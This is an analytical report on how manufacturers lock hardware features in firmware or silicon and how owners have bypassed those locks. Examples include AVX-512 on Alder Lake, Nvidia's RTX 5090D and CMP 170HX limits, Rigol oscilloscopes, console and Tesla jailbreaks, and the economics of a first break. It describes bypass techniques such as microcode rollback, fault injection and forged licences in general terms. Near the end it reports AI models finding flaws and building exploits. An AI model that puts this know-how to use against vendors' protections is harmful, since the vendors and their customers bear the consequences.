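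Records of failed attacks would be more direct evidence. Security researchers could report how long they spent attacking the licence check and which approaches they tried, or Intel could publish the flaws it has found and fixed. An independent laboratory could also test the lock's strength by attacking a sample of processors with a fixed budget, without waiting for customers to want the features.

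The second-hand market may provide another test. As companies replace their fourth- and fifth-generation servers, hobbyists will be able to buy the processors cheaply and experiment on them without worrying about Intel's support. If Intel no longer sells licences by then, a bypass will be the only way to enable the features. Some owners may try, though they will still need a reason to want faster file compression or network load balancing.

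## Limits set in firmware and limits cut into silicon

With Intel On Demand, Intel left working circuits in every processor because it hoped to sell them later. This was a firmware limit, which keeps the circuit intact but uses a check to control access to it. A manufacturer that doesn't plan to sell the function can instead set a silicon limit by leaving the circuit out or permanently disconnecting it.

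A buyer can't tell from the word "fused" whether a chip's limit is set in firmware or in silicon. In rollback protection, eFuses only store a number that code checks, but in a silicon limit the fuse controls the circuit directly.

A firmware limit lets the manufacturer change how many chips it limits after making them. Suppose it makes 200,000 identical chips, planning to limit half of them, and customers then order 130,000 unlimited ones. With a firmware limit, it can load different firmware onto 30,000 of the limited chips. If it has already set the fuses, it is 30,000 unlimited chips short and has 30,000 limited chips that nobody ordered.

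Fusing adds little to production costs because both versions share a design and the factory sets the fuses at the end. Leaving the circuit out, as Intel eventually did with the 486SX, saves space on the chip but requires a second design. In *Nvidia's RTX 5090D will likely be identical to the standard GPU*, Temsamani notes that a firmware limit saves money by keeping the chips identical, but expects someone to find a way to unlock any chip that the maker has not physically cut. Temsamani cites AMD's three-core Phenom II X3, on which some owners could switch on a fourth core.

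The manufacturer cannot reverse a silicon limit either, whereas Nvidia could remove its mining limiter with a new driver. But this also protects the limit from accidents and theft, because there is no unrestricted driver to release by mistake and a stolen signing key could not restore the missing circuit.

### AVX-512 on Intel's Alder Lake processors

Intel tried both a firmware limit and a silicon limit on one product within five months. Both applied to AVX-512, a set of instructions that work on 512 bits of data at a time, which speeds up some scientific and professional programs. Alder Lake, Intel's desktop processor family of late 2021, combined large performance cores, which had AVX-512, with small efficiency cores, which did not. Cutress and Frumusanu (2021) explain in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* that an operating system cannot tell in advance which core a program will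 need. A program that tried to use AVX-512 on an efficiency core could crash the computer.

Intel therefore dropped the instructions. Before the launch, AnandTech's *Instruction Sets* reported that Intel would physically fuse them off, so even owners who turned off the efficiency cores would not be able to use the instructions.

The first chips had no such fuse set. In their review of 4 November 2021, Cutress and Frumusanu turned off the efficiency cores on an Asus motherboard, found a menu option for AVX-512, and got almost the full set of instructions planned for Intel's next server processors. Their research suggested that the basic firmware Intel supplies to motherboard makers still contained an AVX-512 setting that Intel had only hidden. Asus, Gigabyte and ASRock had found the setting, and MSI soon added the option too.

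Intel's business partners undid this limit. They had their own firmware engineers and wanted their boards to offer more than their competitors' boards did. Their customers needed a suitable board but no technical skill.

Cutress and Frumusanu thought Intel could remove the function entirely, support it officially, or treat it like overclocking, with no guarantees. Intel first told the Taiwanese press that it would take the last approach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Nukes Alder Lake's AVX-512 Support, Now Fuses It Off in Silicon*. But in early January 2022, Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs* relayed a report that new microcode (the processor's own firmware) would block the workarounds, and motherboard updates without the option appeared that week.

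The update worked only on boards whose owners installed it. In February, within weeks of its release, MSI bypassed it by letting users switch between the older and newer firmware. A processor loads its microcode each time it starts, and these chips evidently still accepted the older version, so Intel had no effective rollback protection.

Intel then began fusing off AVX-512 in the silicon, as Killian (2022) reported on 3 March in *Intel Starts Fusing Off AVX-512 In Alder Lake Silicon*. Later that month, Intel's *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* confirmed that the company would fuse off the instructions on all the mobile chips and most of the desktop ones, but had not done so on some early desktop chips. There appears to be no publicly known way to restore the instructions on a fused chip.

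Owners of the early chips could keep AVX-512 by staying on old firmware and forgoing later fixes. They also had to make sure their operating system did not load newer microcode, as Linux can when the computer starts. A commenter on Launchpad, Ubuntu Linux's bug tracker, linked the loss of AVX-512 to Intel's microcode release of 10 May 2022, though the release notes did not mention the removal.

The risk of crashes explains why Intel dropped AVX-512, but not why it later fused the feature off, since the people using it had already turned off the efficiency cores. Tom's Hardware thought Intel wanted these users to buy its more expensive Xeon processors. Intel may also have wanted to avoid complaints about a feature it had never tested for sale. Cutress and Frumusanu were told that dropping AVX-512 from the official feature list had spared Intel that testing.

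### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia limited the RTX 5090D to comply with US export rules, which restrict sales of powerful AI chips to China. Its previous top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had also been too powerful to export, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090D with a silicon limit. The new card had 12.8% fewer cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. Owners could recover some of the lost speed by overclocking it.

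The RTX 5090D had the same number of cores, the same clock speeds and the same 32 GB of memory as the ordinary RTX 5090. Only its advertised AI throughput was lower, by 29%, at 2,375 trillion operations per second against 3,352 trillion. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* gives the same two figures from Nvidia's product pages. TechNode (2025) reported that the card would go on sale on 30 January 2025 for 16,499 yuan, or about $2,250.

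Nvidia apparently chose the lower figure to fit the export threshold. Under the US rules, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's advertised figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping zeros. Without the shortcut, the RTX 5090D performs 1,187.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of 4,750 when multiplied by 4 bits. *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports the same score, 50 points below the limit. By the same calculation, the ordinary RTX 5090 scores 6,704.

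Nvidia has not explained how it reduced the RTX 5090 D's AI performance. Before the launch, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* relayed a leaker's claim that the card would have the same hardware as the RTX 5090, including the Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic. HWCooling therefore expected a software limit similar to the one on mining. The matching specifications are consistent with a software limit but do not rule out one in silicon, because a fuse could slow the Tensor cores without changing their number.

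Much of the press coverage of the limit came from one post on the Chinese forum Chiphell. According to the post, the card locked itself after "3 seconds" of certain work, could not run alongside other cards and had a fixed power limit. Tom's Hardware thought the lock applied to mining and AI inference but apparently not to generative AI, which is odd because running a chatbot is inference. HotHardware, relying on a machine translation, thought it was a cap on power during any AI task. Nobody appears to have published a measurement that confirms the lock.

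The available measurements cover other kinds of work and do not test the AI limit. In October 2026, PassMark's *GeForce RTX 5090 D vs GeForce RTX 5090*, which collects results from users' computers, showed the ordinary card 8% behind the RTX 5090D in general computing. Only 61 of the results came from RTX 5090D cards, against 11,028 from ordinary ones, so the gap probably reflects differences between the users who submitted them. The figures suggest that Nvidia did not limit general arithmetic.

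The forum post's claim about power was at best incomplete. AleksandarK reports in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D Overclocked to a Staggering 3.4 GHz* that the head of Asus in China physically modified a card to draw up to 1,000 watts instead of 575. The modification bypassed the power limit only on that card and did not affect the AI limit.

No bypass of the AI limit appears to be publicly documented, but the card was on the market only briefly. The US tightened its rules in spring 2025. Wccftech's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* reported a new threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory. The RTX 5090D's bandwidth was about 1,790 gigabytes per second. There was no official sales ban, according to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce, but Nvidia cut off supplies and cancelled unfilled orders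 in the second quarter.

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, has 25% less memory and bandwidth. Its bandwidth is about 1,340 gigabytes per second, just under the threshold. The V2 thus has a physical limit as well as the AI limit, and no firmware can supply the missing memory. Tests by the Chinese site Expreview, relayed by Wccftech, found the V2 1% to 2% slower than the first version in games, but up to 10% slower in AI programs and up to 25% slower in other professional work. Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, a Russian review, likewise found that the limits matter mainly to people running AI models.

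Peddie reported that Chinese customs told importers in May 2026 that it would not admit the V2. The card maker Colorful denied this in June, telling Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, that it was still making and selling the card. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by November export-compliant cards were running short in China and black-market prices for unrestricted AI hardware were surging. Buyers who can get smuggled chips have less need to unlock a restricted one, which is another reason the lack of a known bypass is only limited evidence that the restriction is hard to bypass.

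### The CMP 170HX

Users have measured the limits on the CMP 170HX much more thoroughly. Nvidia released this card, the top model in its mining line, in September 2021. It used the same chip design as the A100, then Nvidia's best data-centre card. Miners paid $4,000 to $5,000 for it. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi, who bought one for physics simulations and tested it in October 2023, reports that used cards sold in China for $400 to $500 after Ethereum stopped using mining.

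Nvidia had taken several steps to stop anyone from using the card as a cheap A100. It enabled only 4,480 of the chip's 6,912 arithmetic units, according to TechPowerUp's *CMP 170HX 10 GB*. The version that niconiconi tested had 8 GB of memory, against 40 GB or more on an A100, and exchanged data with the computer at less than one gigabyte per second. The circuit board lacked the parts needed to link several cards directly.

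Nvidia also throttled the card's arithmetic. In single precision, the standard 32-bit format for graphics and much scientific work, the card performed 0.39 trillion operations per second. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) puts the theoretical maximum for the card's enabled units at 12.63 trillion, 32 times as much. Nvidia left memory bandwidth and integer arithmetic largely unrestricted because mining needs both.

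Users recovered about half of the theoretical maximum speed. niconiconi and Xing each measured around 6.2 trillion operations per second with modified programs, 16 times the throttled rate. The modification worked because Nvidia had slowed one type of instruction, and programs could get the same result using others. The throttled type does two operations at once, while each substitute does one, so the substitutes can probably reach only half the maximum.

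The change restored nearly all of the lost speed in some programs. A fluid simulation went from 27% of an A100's speed to 90%. An electromagnetic simulation had already run at close to the full speed of the memory without modification.

The difference between these two programs lies in how much arithmetic they do for each byte they read from memory. A program's speed depends on whichever runs out first, arithmetic or bandwidth:

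*operations per second = the smaller of (arithmetic limit) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)*

The card's measured bandwidth was about 1.35 trillion bytes per second. With arithmetic limited to 0.39 trillion operations per second, the throttle slows a program only if it does more than 0.39 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.3, operations per byte. The electromagnetic simulation does 0.25, so the limit didn't slow it. The fluid simulation does about 1.7, so it was throttled until the modification raised the threshold to about 4.6.

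Language models gained less. Xing ran one with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to fit in the card's memory, and compared its speed with a prediction for a chip of this size based on an A100's results. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, and even the modified software reached only 14% to 45% of the predicted speed, probably because it could not use the Tensor cores. When generating text, which depends more on memory, compressed versions of the model reached 50% to 78%.

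Other limits on the card remained. In double precision, the 64-bit format that some scientific work requires, it performed about 0.18 trillion operations per second out of a theoretical 6.3 trillion, and the modification halved the actual rate. Xing knew of no way to recover the lost performance. Owners of other CMP models reported restoring some missing connections by altering the circuit board, but niconiconi expected that the chip or its firmware would still limit a 170HX modified this way to an outdated transfer speed.

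Nobody had broken this generation's firmware signature check either. According to niconiconi, a bypass found in 2023 worked on the older RTX 20 cards but not on these.

Users also had to modify each program separately, which required its source code. Much ready-made software relies on libraries built around the throttled instruction. Xing could not get PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training AI models, to use the card's remaining speed. But once someone has adapted a program, the adapted version bypasses the limit on every CMP 170HX.

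### Which limits users could undo

| Product | Limit | Where Nvidia or Intel put it | Could users undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Alder Lake | AVX-512 hidden | Motherboard firmware | Yes, by November 2021 |
| Early Alder Lake | AVX-512 blocked | Microcode | Yes, by keeping or restoring older firmware |
| Later Alder Lake | AVX-512 disabled | Fuses | No known way |
| RTX 5090D | AI throughput cut by 29% | Undisclosed | No known way, but little time to look |
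| RTX 5090D V2 | A quarter less memory and bandwidth | Hardware | No known way |
| CMP 170HX | Single-precision arithmetic throttled | Fuses or firmware | About half recovered, by avoiding the limit |
| CMP 170HX | Double-precision arithmetic throttled | Fuses or firmware | No known way |
| CMP 170HX | Fewer arithmetic units | Silicon | No known way |

No one is known to have restored a circuit that Intel or Nvidia had disconnected. But a silicon limit blocks only the function it disables. niconiconi could not tell whether the throttle on the CMP 170HX was in the fuses or the firmware, but the modified programs would have worked equally well in either case because they did not need the slowed instruction to run at full speed.

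Such a detour is worthwhile only if it is faster than the throttled route. On the CMP 170HX, the throttled route ran at 1/32 of the theoretical maximum and the detour at 1/2. The throttled route on the RTX 5090D still runs at 71% of full speed. The obvious detour is to do AI arithmetic on the card's 21,760 general-purpose cores. Each can do two operations per cycle at 2.41 billion cycles per second, which gives a total of about 105 trillion operations per second. For 4-bit numbers, that is only 9% of the 1,187.5 trillion that the limited Tensor cores still provide. The gap is smaller for the longer numbers common in AI training, but a mild limit on a very fast unit is harder to get around this way than a severe limit on an ordinary instruction.

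AVX-512 lies between these cases. Programs can do the same calculations with older instructions that handle 256 bits at a time, so fusing off AVX-512 made those calculations slower but did not prevent them.

A manufacturer can prevent such workarounds by limiting something that every method of computation needs. Memory bandwidth nearly fits that description, because all the instructions on a chip draw data from the same memory. Nvidia could not cut bandwidth on the CMP 170HX without ruining the card for mining. It did cut bandwidth on the RTX 5090D V2. The cut barely affected gamers, but it also slowed AI programs by no more than 10% in Expreview's tests.

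## One bypass for every device or one per device: locks on instruments, vehicles and consoles

A reusable bypass, once found, can be applied to every device of a model with almost no further effort or expense. One example is a program adapted to avoid the CMP 170HX's throttle. A per-device bypass, such as the modification that let one RTX 5090D draw more power, requires new work or equipment for each device.

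How far a bypass spreads depends on whether one bypass works on every device or each device needs its own. Suppose researchers spend $200,000 breaking a lock for the first time, and 10,000 people own the locked device. If the result is a file that anyone can download, unlocking all 10,000 devices costs nothing more, and the average cost is $20 per device. If each device also needs $500 worth of parts and skilled labour, unlocking them all costs another $5 million, and the average rises to $520.

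Somebody else has already spent the $200,000, so an owner need only compare the remaining cost with the gain. If the locked function is worth $300 to every owner, all 10,000 have a reason to use the free file, but none has a reason to pay $500. If its value ranges evenly from nothing to $1,000, about half would pay. The cost of the first break therefore affects whether and when a lock fails, and the cost of unlocking each further device affects how many devices stay locked.

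### Forged licences for oscilloscopes

An oscilloscope graphs an electrical signal over time, and its bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency it can measure accurately. The Chinese manufacturer Rigol limited its DS1054Z oscilloscope to 50 MHz, although the hardware could handle 100 MHz. Hackaday's *How to get 50 more zed from your Rigol DS1054Z* (2014) describes an owner who used a forged licence to unlock the full bandwidth, twice the storage and several paid functions for analysing signals.

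Each forged Rigol licence was tied to the serial number of one instrument, much as an Intel On Demand licence is tied to one processor. This did not protect Rigol, because outsiders could produce a valid licence for any serial number. They had evidently obtained or worked out the secret Rigol used to make licences.

Owners had been upgrading Rigol's instruments for years by then. Hackaday's *Update 50MHz to 100MHz scope conversion* (March 2010) covered a firmware change that doubled the bandwidth of an earlier model. Some readers worried about reliability and calibration, but one replied that owners had nothing to lose because they could reverse the change. Owners saved more on the more expensive models. Hackaday's *Upgrading Rigol's more expensive oscilloscopes* (2015) reports that an owner gave an $800 instrument the functions of one that sold for $2,500.

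The 2015 article also suggests that Rigol was designing its products to attract hobbyists who wanted the free upgrade. That would make commercial sense if those hobbyists would otherwise have bought nothing and companies that need a calibrated instrument with a warranty kept paying for the better model. Rigol's behaviour only partly fits this theory. atomic14's *Oscilloscope firmware unlock tracker* calls the DS1054Z's unlock stable for a decade, but notes that updates can lock some newer Rigol models again. Ordinary hobbyists clearly used these bypasses, though nobody seems to have counted how many did.

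### A mistake in code that nobody could change

The Nintendo Switch, a games console built around an Nvidia Tegra chip, is supposed to run only Nintendo-approved software. In April 2018 the hardware hacker Katherine Temkin and the ReSwitched team published a way around this restriction. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) quotes Temkin blaming a "coding mistake" in the boot ROM of most Tegra devices. Every later signature check on the console depends on the boot ROM.

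Nintendo had shipped about 15 million Switch consoles by then. All of them were vulnerable, with no apparent fix, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. The code was stored permanently in the chip, where neither owners nor the companies could change it, so Nvidia and Nintendo could correct the mistake only in chips they had not yet made.

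The bypass required physical access to the console during startup, which its owner has. It could be reused on other consoles with little extra effort. A second group, fail0verflow, said its own version needed no modification to the console.

*ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* says the mistake was so obvious that several people had found it independently. Its publisher, fail0verflow, had been wary of releasing it because of piracy, but concluded that somebody else, perhaps a seller of piracy chips, would publish anyway. The Register reported that another group was already building custom firmware around the same flaw or a similar one, which would spare owners most of the technical work.

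### Breaks that stayed in the laboratory

Tesla sells upgrades for its cars that switch on equipment the car already has. In August 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack that unlocks such upgrades without payment. It enabled rear heated seats and faster acceleration, according to TechSpot's *Researchers jailbreak Tesla using unpatchable AMD hardware flaw* (2023). The researchers, quoted in The Drive's *Tesla hackers find unpatchable jailbreak to unlock paid features for free*, said Tesla had begun using the car's computer to sell these features.

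The attack used fault injection, which physically disturbs a chip so that it makes a mistake at a critical moment. Tesla could not fix the weakness with an update because it was in the AMD chip inside the car's computer. The flaw is therefore permanent, but someone with suitable equipment and physical access to the computer has to repeat the attack on each car.

The researchers also extracted the key that identifies the car to Tesla's service network, according to HKCERT's *Tesla infotainment jailbreak unlocks paid features extracts secrets* (2023). Each car has its own key, so extracting one does not reveal the others. There is no public evidence that ordinary owners used the attack to unlock features.

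Farmers have a stronger reason to want access to their machines, because they lose money waiting for a dealer when a tractor breaks down during harvest. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2022, a researcher known as Sick Codes showed how to bypass the locks on two widely used John Deere touchscreens. Sick Codes first gained a certified dealer's access to the displays, which opened their diagnostic records. The Drive's *Hacker gains access to tractor diagnostics with new John Deere hack* reports that Sick Codes then gained complete control of the displays, but only after wiring extra electronics into them.

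Sick Codes celebrated by running the game Doom on a display. Hackaday's *Did you see a John Deere tractor cracked at DEF CON* (2022) says that, to Hackaday's knowledge, the work involved only displays in a laboratory, not a tractor in the field. It was unclear whether Sick Codes had reached the systems that run the tractor or only its screen. iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* supports farmers' right to repair their machines, but also says the demonstration was a long way from putting new software on a working combine harvester.

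Deere said Sick Codes needed "invasive/persistent physical access" and took the hardware apart, according to Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move*. Deere had an interest in playing down the result, but its description matches the independent accounts. There is no sign that farmers adopted the method.

### Three locks that lasted

**Nvidia's signed firmware** has kept some of its graphics cards slow for more than a decade under Nouveau, a free Linux driver written by volunteers. The cards start at a low clock speed, and the driver has to raise it. Airlie's conference presentation *nouveau* reports that Nvidia began requiring signed firmware with the second generation of Maxwell cards in 2014. Nouveau's developers cannot produce Nvidia's signature, so their driver cannot raise the speed.

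The lock still appears to hold on most Maxwell cards and on the two generations that followed, Pascal and Volta. According to the Nouveau project's status page, there is "little hope" of a solution for those with signed firmware. Ekstrand (2025), in *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, describes most of them as permanently stuck at their starting speed. Nouveau can run newer cards at full speed only because Nvidia changed its policy. LWN reported in 2023 that, from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards, a processor on the card runs Nvidia's firmware, which can raise the speed, and that Nvidia lets Linux distributors ship that firmware.

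**AMD's vendor lock** ties a server processor to the company that sold the server. The vendor sets fuses in the processor, which then will not start with another vendor's firmware. Dell told the news site ServeTheHome that the lock protects customers against attackers who hide in firmware. ServeTheHome objected that it also makes processors harder to reuse and so shortens their useful lives. Lenovo uses the same lock on servers and workstations, and Tom's Hardware judged in *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* that a thief would find the lock extremely difficult to undo.

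The vendor lock appears to have no public bypass as of late 2026. In May, AMD (2026) announced fixes for several flaws in its processors' security hardware, which enforces the lock, but none concerned the lock itself. The Berlin team's attack on Tesla built on its earlier research into AMD chips, so a laboratory might be able to defeat the lock on a single processor by similar means. Few buyers of used processors would pay for that when they could buy an unlocked processor or a server from the vendor their processor is locked to.

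**The Xbox One**, Microsoft's 2013 games console, is the best evidence of a strong lock, because the prospect of free games gave people a reason to break it. Its hardware protection survived until March 2026, when security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on its boot ROM. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* calls this the first public, reproducible breach at that level.

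Gaasedelen also used fault injection. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, finding the right conditions took between 100,000 and several million restarts. Under those conditions, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. If each attempt took three seconds, opening one console would take more than eight hours on average.

Microsoft cannot patch the flaw on consoles it has already sold. But the attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires hardware changes to each console, so it is not practical for ordinary owners, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026). Someone could try to package the method in an add-on chip for owners to install, which would lower the cost per console, but in March that was only speculation.

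| Lock | First public break | What each further device needs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigol DS1054Z options | By November 2014 | A forged licence | Open |
| Nintendo Switch start-up check | April 2018 | Brief access at power-up | Open on consoles sold before then |
| John Deere displays | August 2022 | Disassembly and added electronics | No known use by farmers |
| Tesla paid features | August 2023 | A physical attack on the car's computer | No known use by ordinary owners |
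| Nvidia firmware signatures, for Nouveau | None known | Unknown | Holds on older cards; Nvidia gave access on newer ones |
| AMD vendor lock | None known | Unknown | Apparently holds |
| Xbox One boot ROM | March 2026 | Hardware changes and many attempts | Broken on the 2013 model only |

### What kept them closed

The Switch also had read-only start-up code, so such code cannot be the whole explanation. Its effect depends on how well the manufacturer wrote and checked it before making the chip. The Xbox One's boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily.

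Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) review more than fifty attacks on circuit boards in *SoK* and conclude that sound design and careful implementation could have prevented most of them. Attacking a chip is much more expensive than attacking the board around it, because the parts an attacker has to manipulate on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, and the tools are cheaper.

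Microsoft based the Xbox One's design on this difference in cost. Harrison and colleagues cite a talk by Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, who said the company had not worried about tampering inside the chip because that would cost more than several video games. It did treat "every exposed pin" on the board as a possible way in. The lock only had to make an attack cost each owner more than they would save on games, and by that standard it still works, even on the 2013 model.

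If each device has its own key, an attacker who extracts the key from one device cannot use it on the others. Unique keys do not help if outsiders can forge the manufacturer's licences, as with Rigol, or if every device shares a flaw that lets owners skip the check, as with the Switch.

Some manufacturers also gave owners a legal alternative to breaking the lock. Microsoft offered a $19 developer mode that let people run their own programs on an Xbox One. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that this reduced the motive to break the console. Sony had earlier supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so open-source programmers left its protection alone, while many worked on breaking the original Xbox. Users of Nouveau, the open-source driver for Nvidia cards, have an even easier alternative, because Nvidia's own driver is free of charge and runs the cards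 at full speed.

Bypassing Nvidia's firmware or AMD's vendor lock gains little, which explains much of why they have survived, as it does for Intel On Demand. Their survival is therefore weaker evidence of strength than the Xbox One's.

The motive to break a lock can also appear years after the product goes on sale. Barr (2026) reports in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* that efforts to break the PlayStation 5 intensified after Sony announced it would stop producing discs for new games by 2028. A reusable bypass released in September 2026 works on almost every version of the console's firmware, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version*. Barr still expects that the vast majority of players will never bother with one.

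### How one opened device helps with the rest

A per-device bypass can lead to a reusable one. Manufacturers often encrypt firmware so that outsiders cannot search it for flaws. Someone who opens a single device in a laboratory may be able to read the code that every device of that model runs. With Gaasedelen's attack, researchers can decrypt all of the Xbox One's start-up firmware. If they find a flaw there that software alone can exploit, owners will be able to use it without Gaasedelen's equipment. Hackaday made a similar point about Deere, whose displays turned out to run outdated software that might have known flaws.

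The code can also make the maker's next product easier to attack. Nintendo's Switch 2 had no known software bypass until October 2026, when Sammy Hajhamid released a jailbreak, which lets a device run software its maker has not approved. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) explains that the 2018 break, which relied on a mistake in the original Switch's chip, had made that console's code readable. The Switch 2 does not contain that chip, but Hajhamid expected part of its system software to resemble the old version and looked for flaws there.

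### AI and the cost of the first break

Hajhamid did much of this work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could operate both consoles, watch their screens and restart them after a crash. Codex needed help to reach its first goal, running outside code on the Switch 2, but it found a usable flaw in a programming app that was made for the older Switch and also runs on the new console. Hajhamid chose which part of the system to attack next. The jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort.

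The jailbreak was reusable but inconvenient. Each user had to buy the app for $25, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbroken for the first time thanks to AI*. Harper (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* that its effects disappeared when the console was turned off.

The jailbreak also lasted less than three weeks on updated consoles. Nintendo apparently removed the app from its shop within days, and a system update on 10 November closed the flaw, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*. Unlike the 2018 mistake, this flaw was in software that Nintendo could change. Owners who already had the app and refused the update could presumably keep using the jailbreak.

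Other evidence suggests that AI is making such flaws much cheaper to find. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described tests of its new model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced dozens of findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The new model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Some engineers with no security training asked the new model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

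These costs may not apply to locked devices, because their firmware is often encrypted, while OpenBSD and Firefox publish their source code. Arteris, which sells chip technology, reports in *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery* that the Anthropic model also found chains of firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones, but it gives no costs.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of the first break in the earlier example from $200,000 to $20,000. With a reusable bypass, the average cost per device, across all 10,000, falls from $20 to $2. With a per-device bypass, it falls only from $520 to $502, because each device still needs $500 of parts and labour. Cheaper research could eventually reduce that $500 too, for instance if someone finds a software flaw that makes the equipment unnecessary.

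A fall in the cost of attacks may have a larger effect on locks that few people have tried to break. If 300 owners would each gain $100 from a bypass, their combined gain of $30,000 would not justify a $200,000 attack but would justify a $20,000 one. AMD's vendor lock and Intel On Demand could both become worth attacking in this way, even if the locks and the owners' needs stayed the same.

Manufacturers can use the same models to find mistakes before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. A manufacturer can keep finding and fixing mistakes in updatable software after the sale, but it has to find any mistake in a boot ROM before making the chip. The chips already in use went through review before these models existed.

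## What a bypass earns and what it risks

Even a cheap first break needs someone to pay for it, and whoever pays will usually expect a return. A bypass pays when:

*n*(*g* − *c*) > *F* + *L*

- *n* is the number of devices on which people will use the bypass.
- *g* is what the bypass earns or saves on one device, from the day it works until the restriction stops mattering.
- *c* is the cost of applying it to one device, including parts, labour and any support the owner gives up.
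- *F* is the cost of the first break, including failed attempts.
- *L* is the expected legal loss: the chance that the vendor catches and penalises the people involved, multiplied by what the penalty would cost them.

With a reusable bypass, *c* is close to zero, so even a small gain will repay *F* once enough people use the bypass, unless *L* grows just as fast.

The condition adds up everyone's gains and losses. Often one company pays *F* while thousands of owners gain *g*, and the company and each owner must gain more than they lose.

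### What the full mining bypass was worth

ForkLog's figures show that NiceHash's full bypass of May 2022 regained about 37 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti. On 13 May, the mining pool F2Pool (2022) put Ethereum miners' income at $0.03 per MH/s. It did not state the period, but it must have meant a day, because miners earned $969.4 million that month, according to The Block's *Ethereum mining revenues fell by roughly 27% in May* (2022). Dividing that by 31 days and by the network's peak hash rate gives $0.028 per MH/s per day.

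Ethereum stopped mining 131 days after NiceHash announced the bypass, so the gain per card was 37 × $0.03 × 131, or about $145. NiceHash has not published what the bypass cost. If *F* was $1 million, and *c* and *L* were zero, the gain from about 6,900 cards would have covered it. Those cards would have made up less than 0.1% of the Ethereum network's hash rate.

This estimate is too generous because mining income soon fell, from $0.022 per MH/s to $0.013 in the two weeks to 24 June (F2Pool, 2022).

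| Daily income per MH/s | Gain per card | Cards needed to repay $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 throughout | $145 | 6,900 |
| Falling steadily between F2Pool's figures, then $0.013 | $83 | 12,100 |
| $0.013 throughout | $63 | 15,900 |

Electricity reduces the gain further. HotHardware's *Crypto Crashed So Hard It May No Longer Be Profitable To Mine* calculated that an RTX 3090 mining at 130 MH/s on 320 watts would lose a little money every day. At F2Pool's June rate, such a card took in about $1.69 a day. Its electricity cost $1.11 a day at the average US price that HotHardware gives, but $1.88 in New England. For an owner who would have mined anyway, only the extra electricity used by the bypass reduced the gain. For an owner who would otherwise have switched the card off, the gain was the card's entire profit at full speed, and there was no profit at New England prices.

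Some of the gain lasted past September. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) found that at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was still mining other currencies the following March, although mining had become almost ten times less profitable.

A full bypass would have been worth much more a year earlier. In September 2021, an RTX 3080 mining at 98 MH/s earned $11.75 a day, according to figures in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022). That is $0.12 per MH/s, four times the May 2022 rate. At the September rate, 6,900 cards gaining 37 MH/s each would have repaid $1 million in about a month. The limiter therefore held back full-speed mining when it was most profitable, although the partial bypasses of 2021 had already captured some of that value.

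### Who paid and who collected

NiceHash could have justified spending $1 million because it earns fees from many miners, whereas the owner of a single card would have gained only $145. An unlocked RTX 3080 Ti would have mined about $460 worth of Ethereum over the 131 days at the May rate, of which NiceHash would have kept $9.20, assuming a 2% fee. It would have needed about 109,000 such cards to recover $1 million.

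That assumes the cards' owners were new customers. If they already used NiceHash, the bypass earned the company a fee only on the extra 37 MH/s, or $2.91 per card, and it would have needed about 344,000 cards. So the bypass was worth most to NiceHash as a way of taking customers from its rivals. Its announcement, which appears in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Have Been Unlocked*, promised owners of limited cards more profit than any other mining software.

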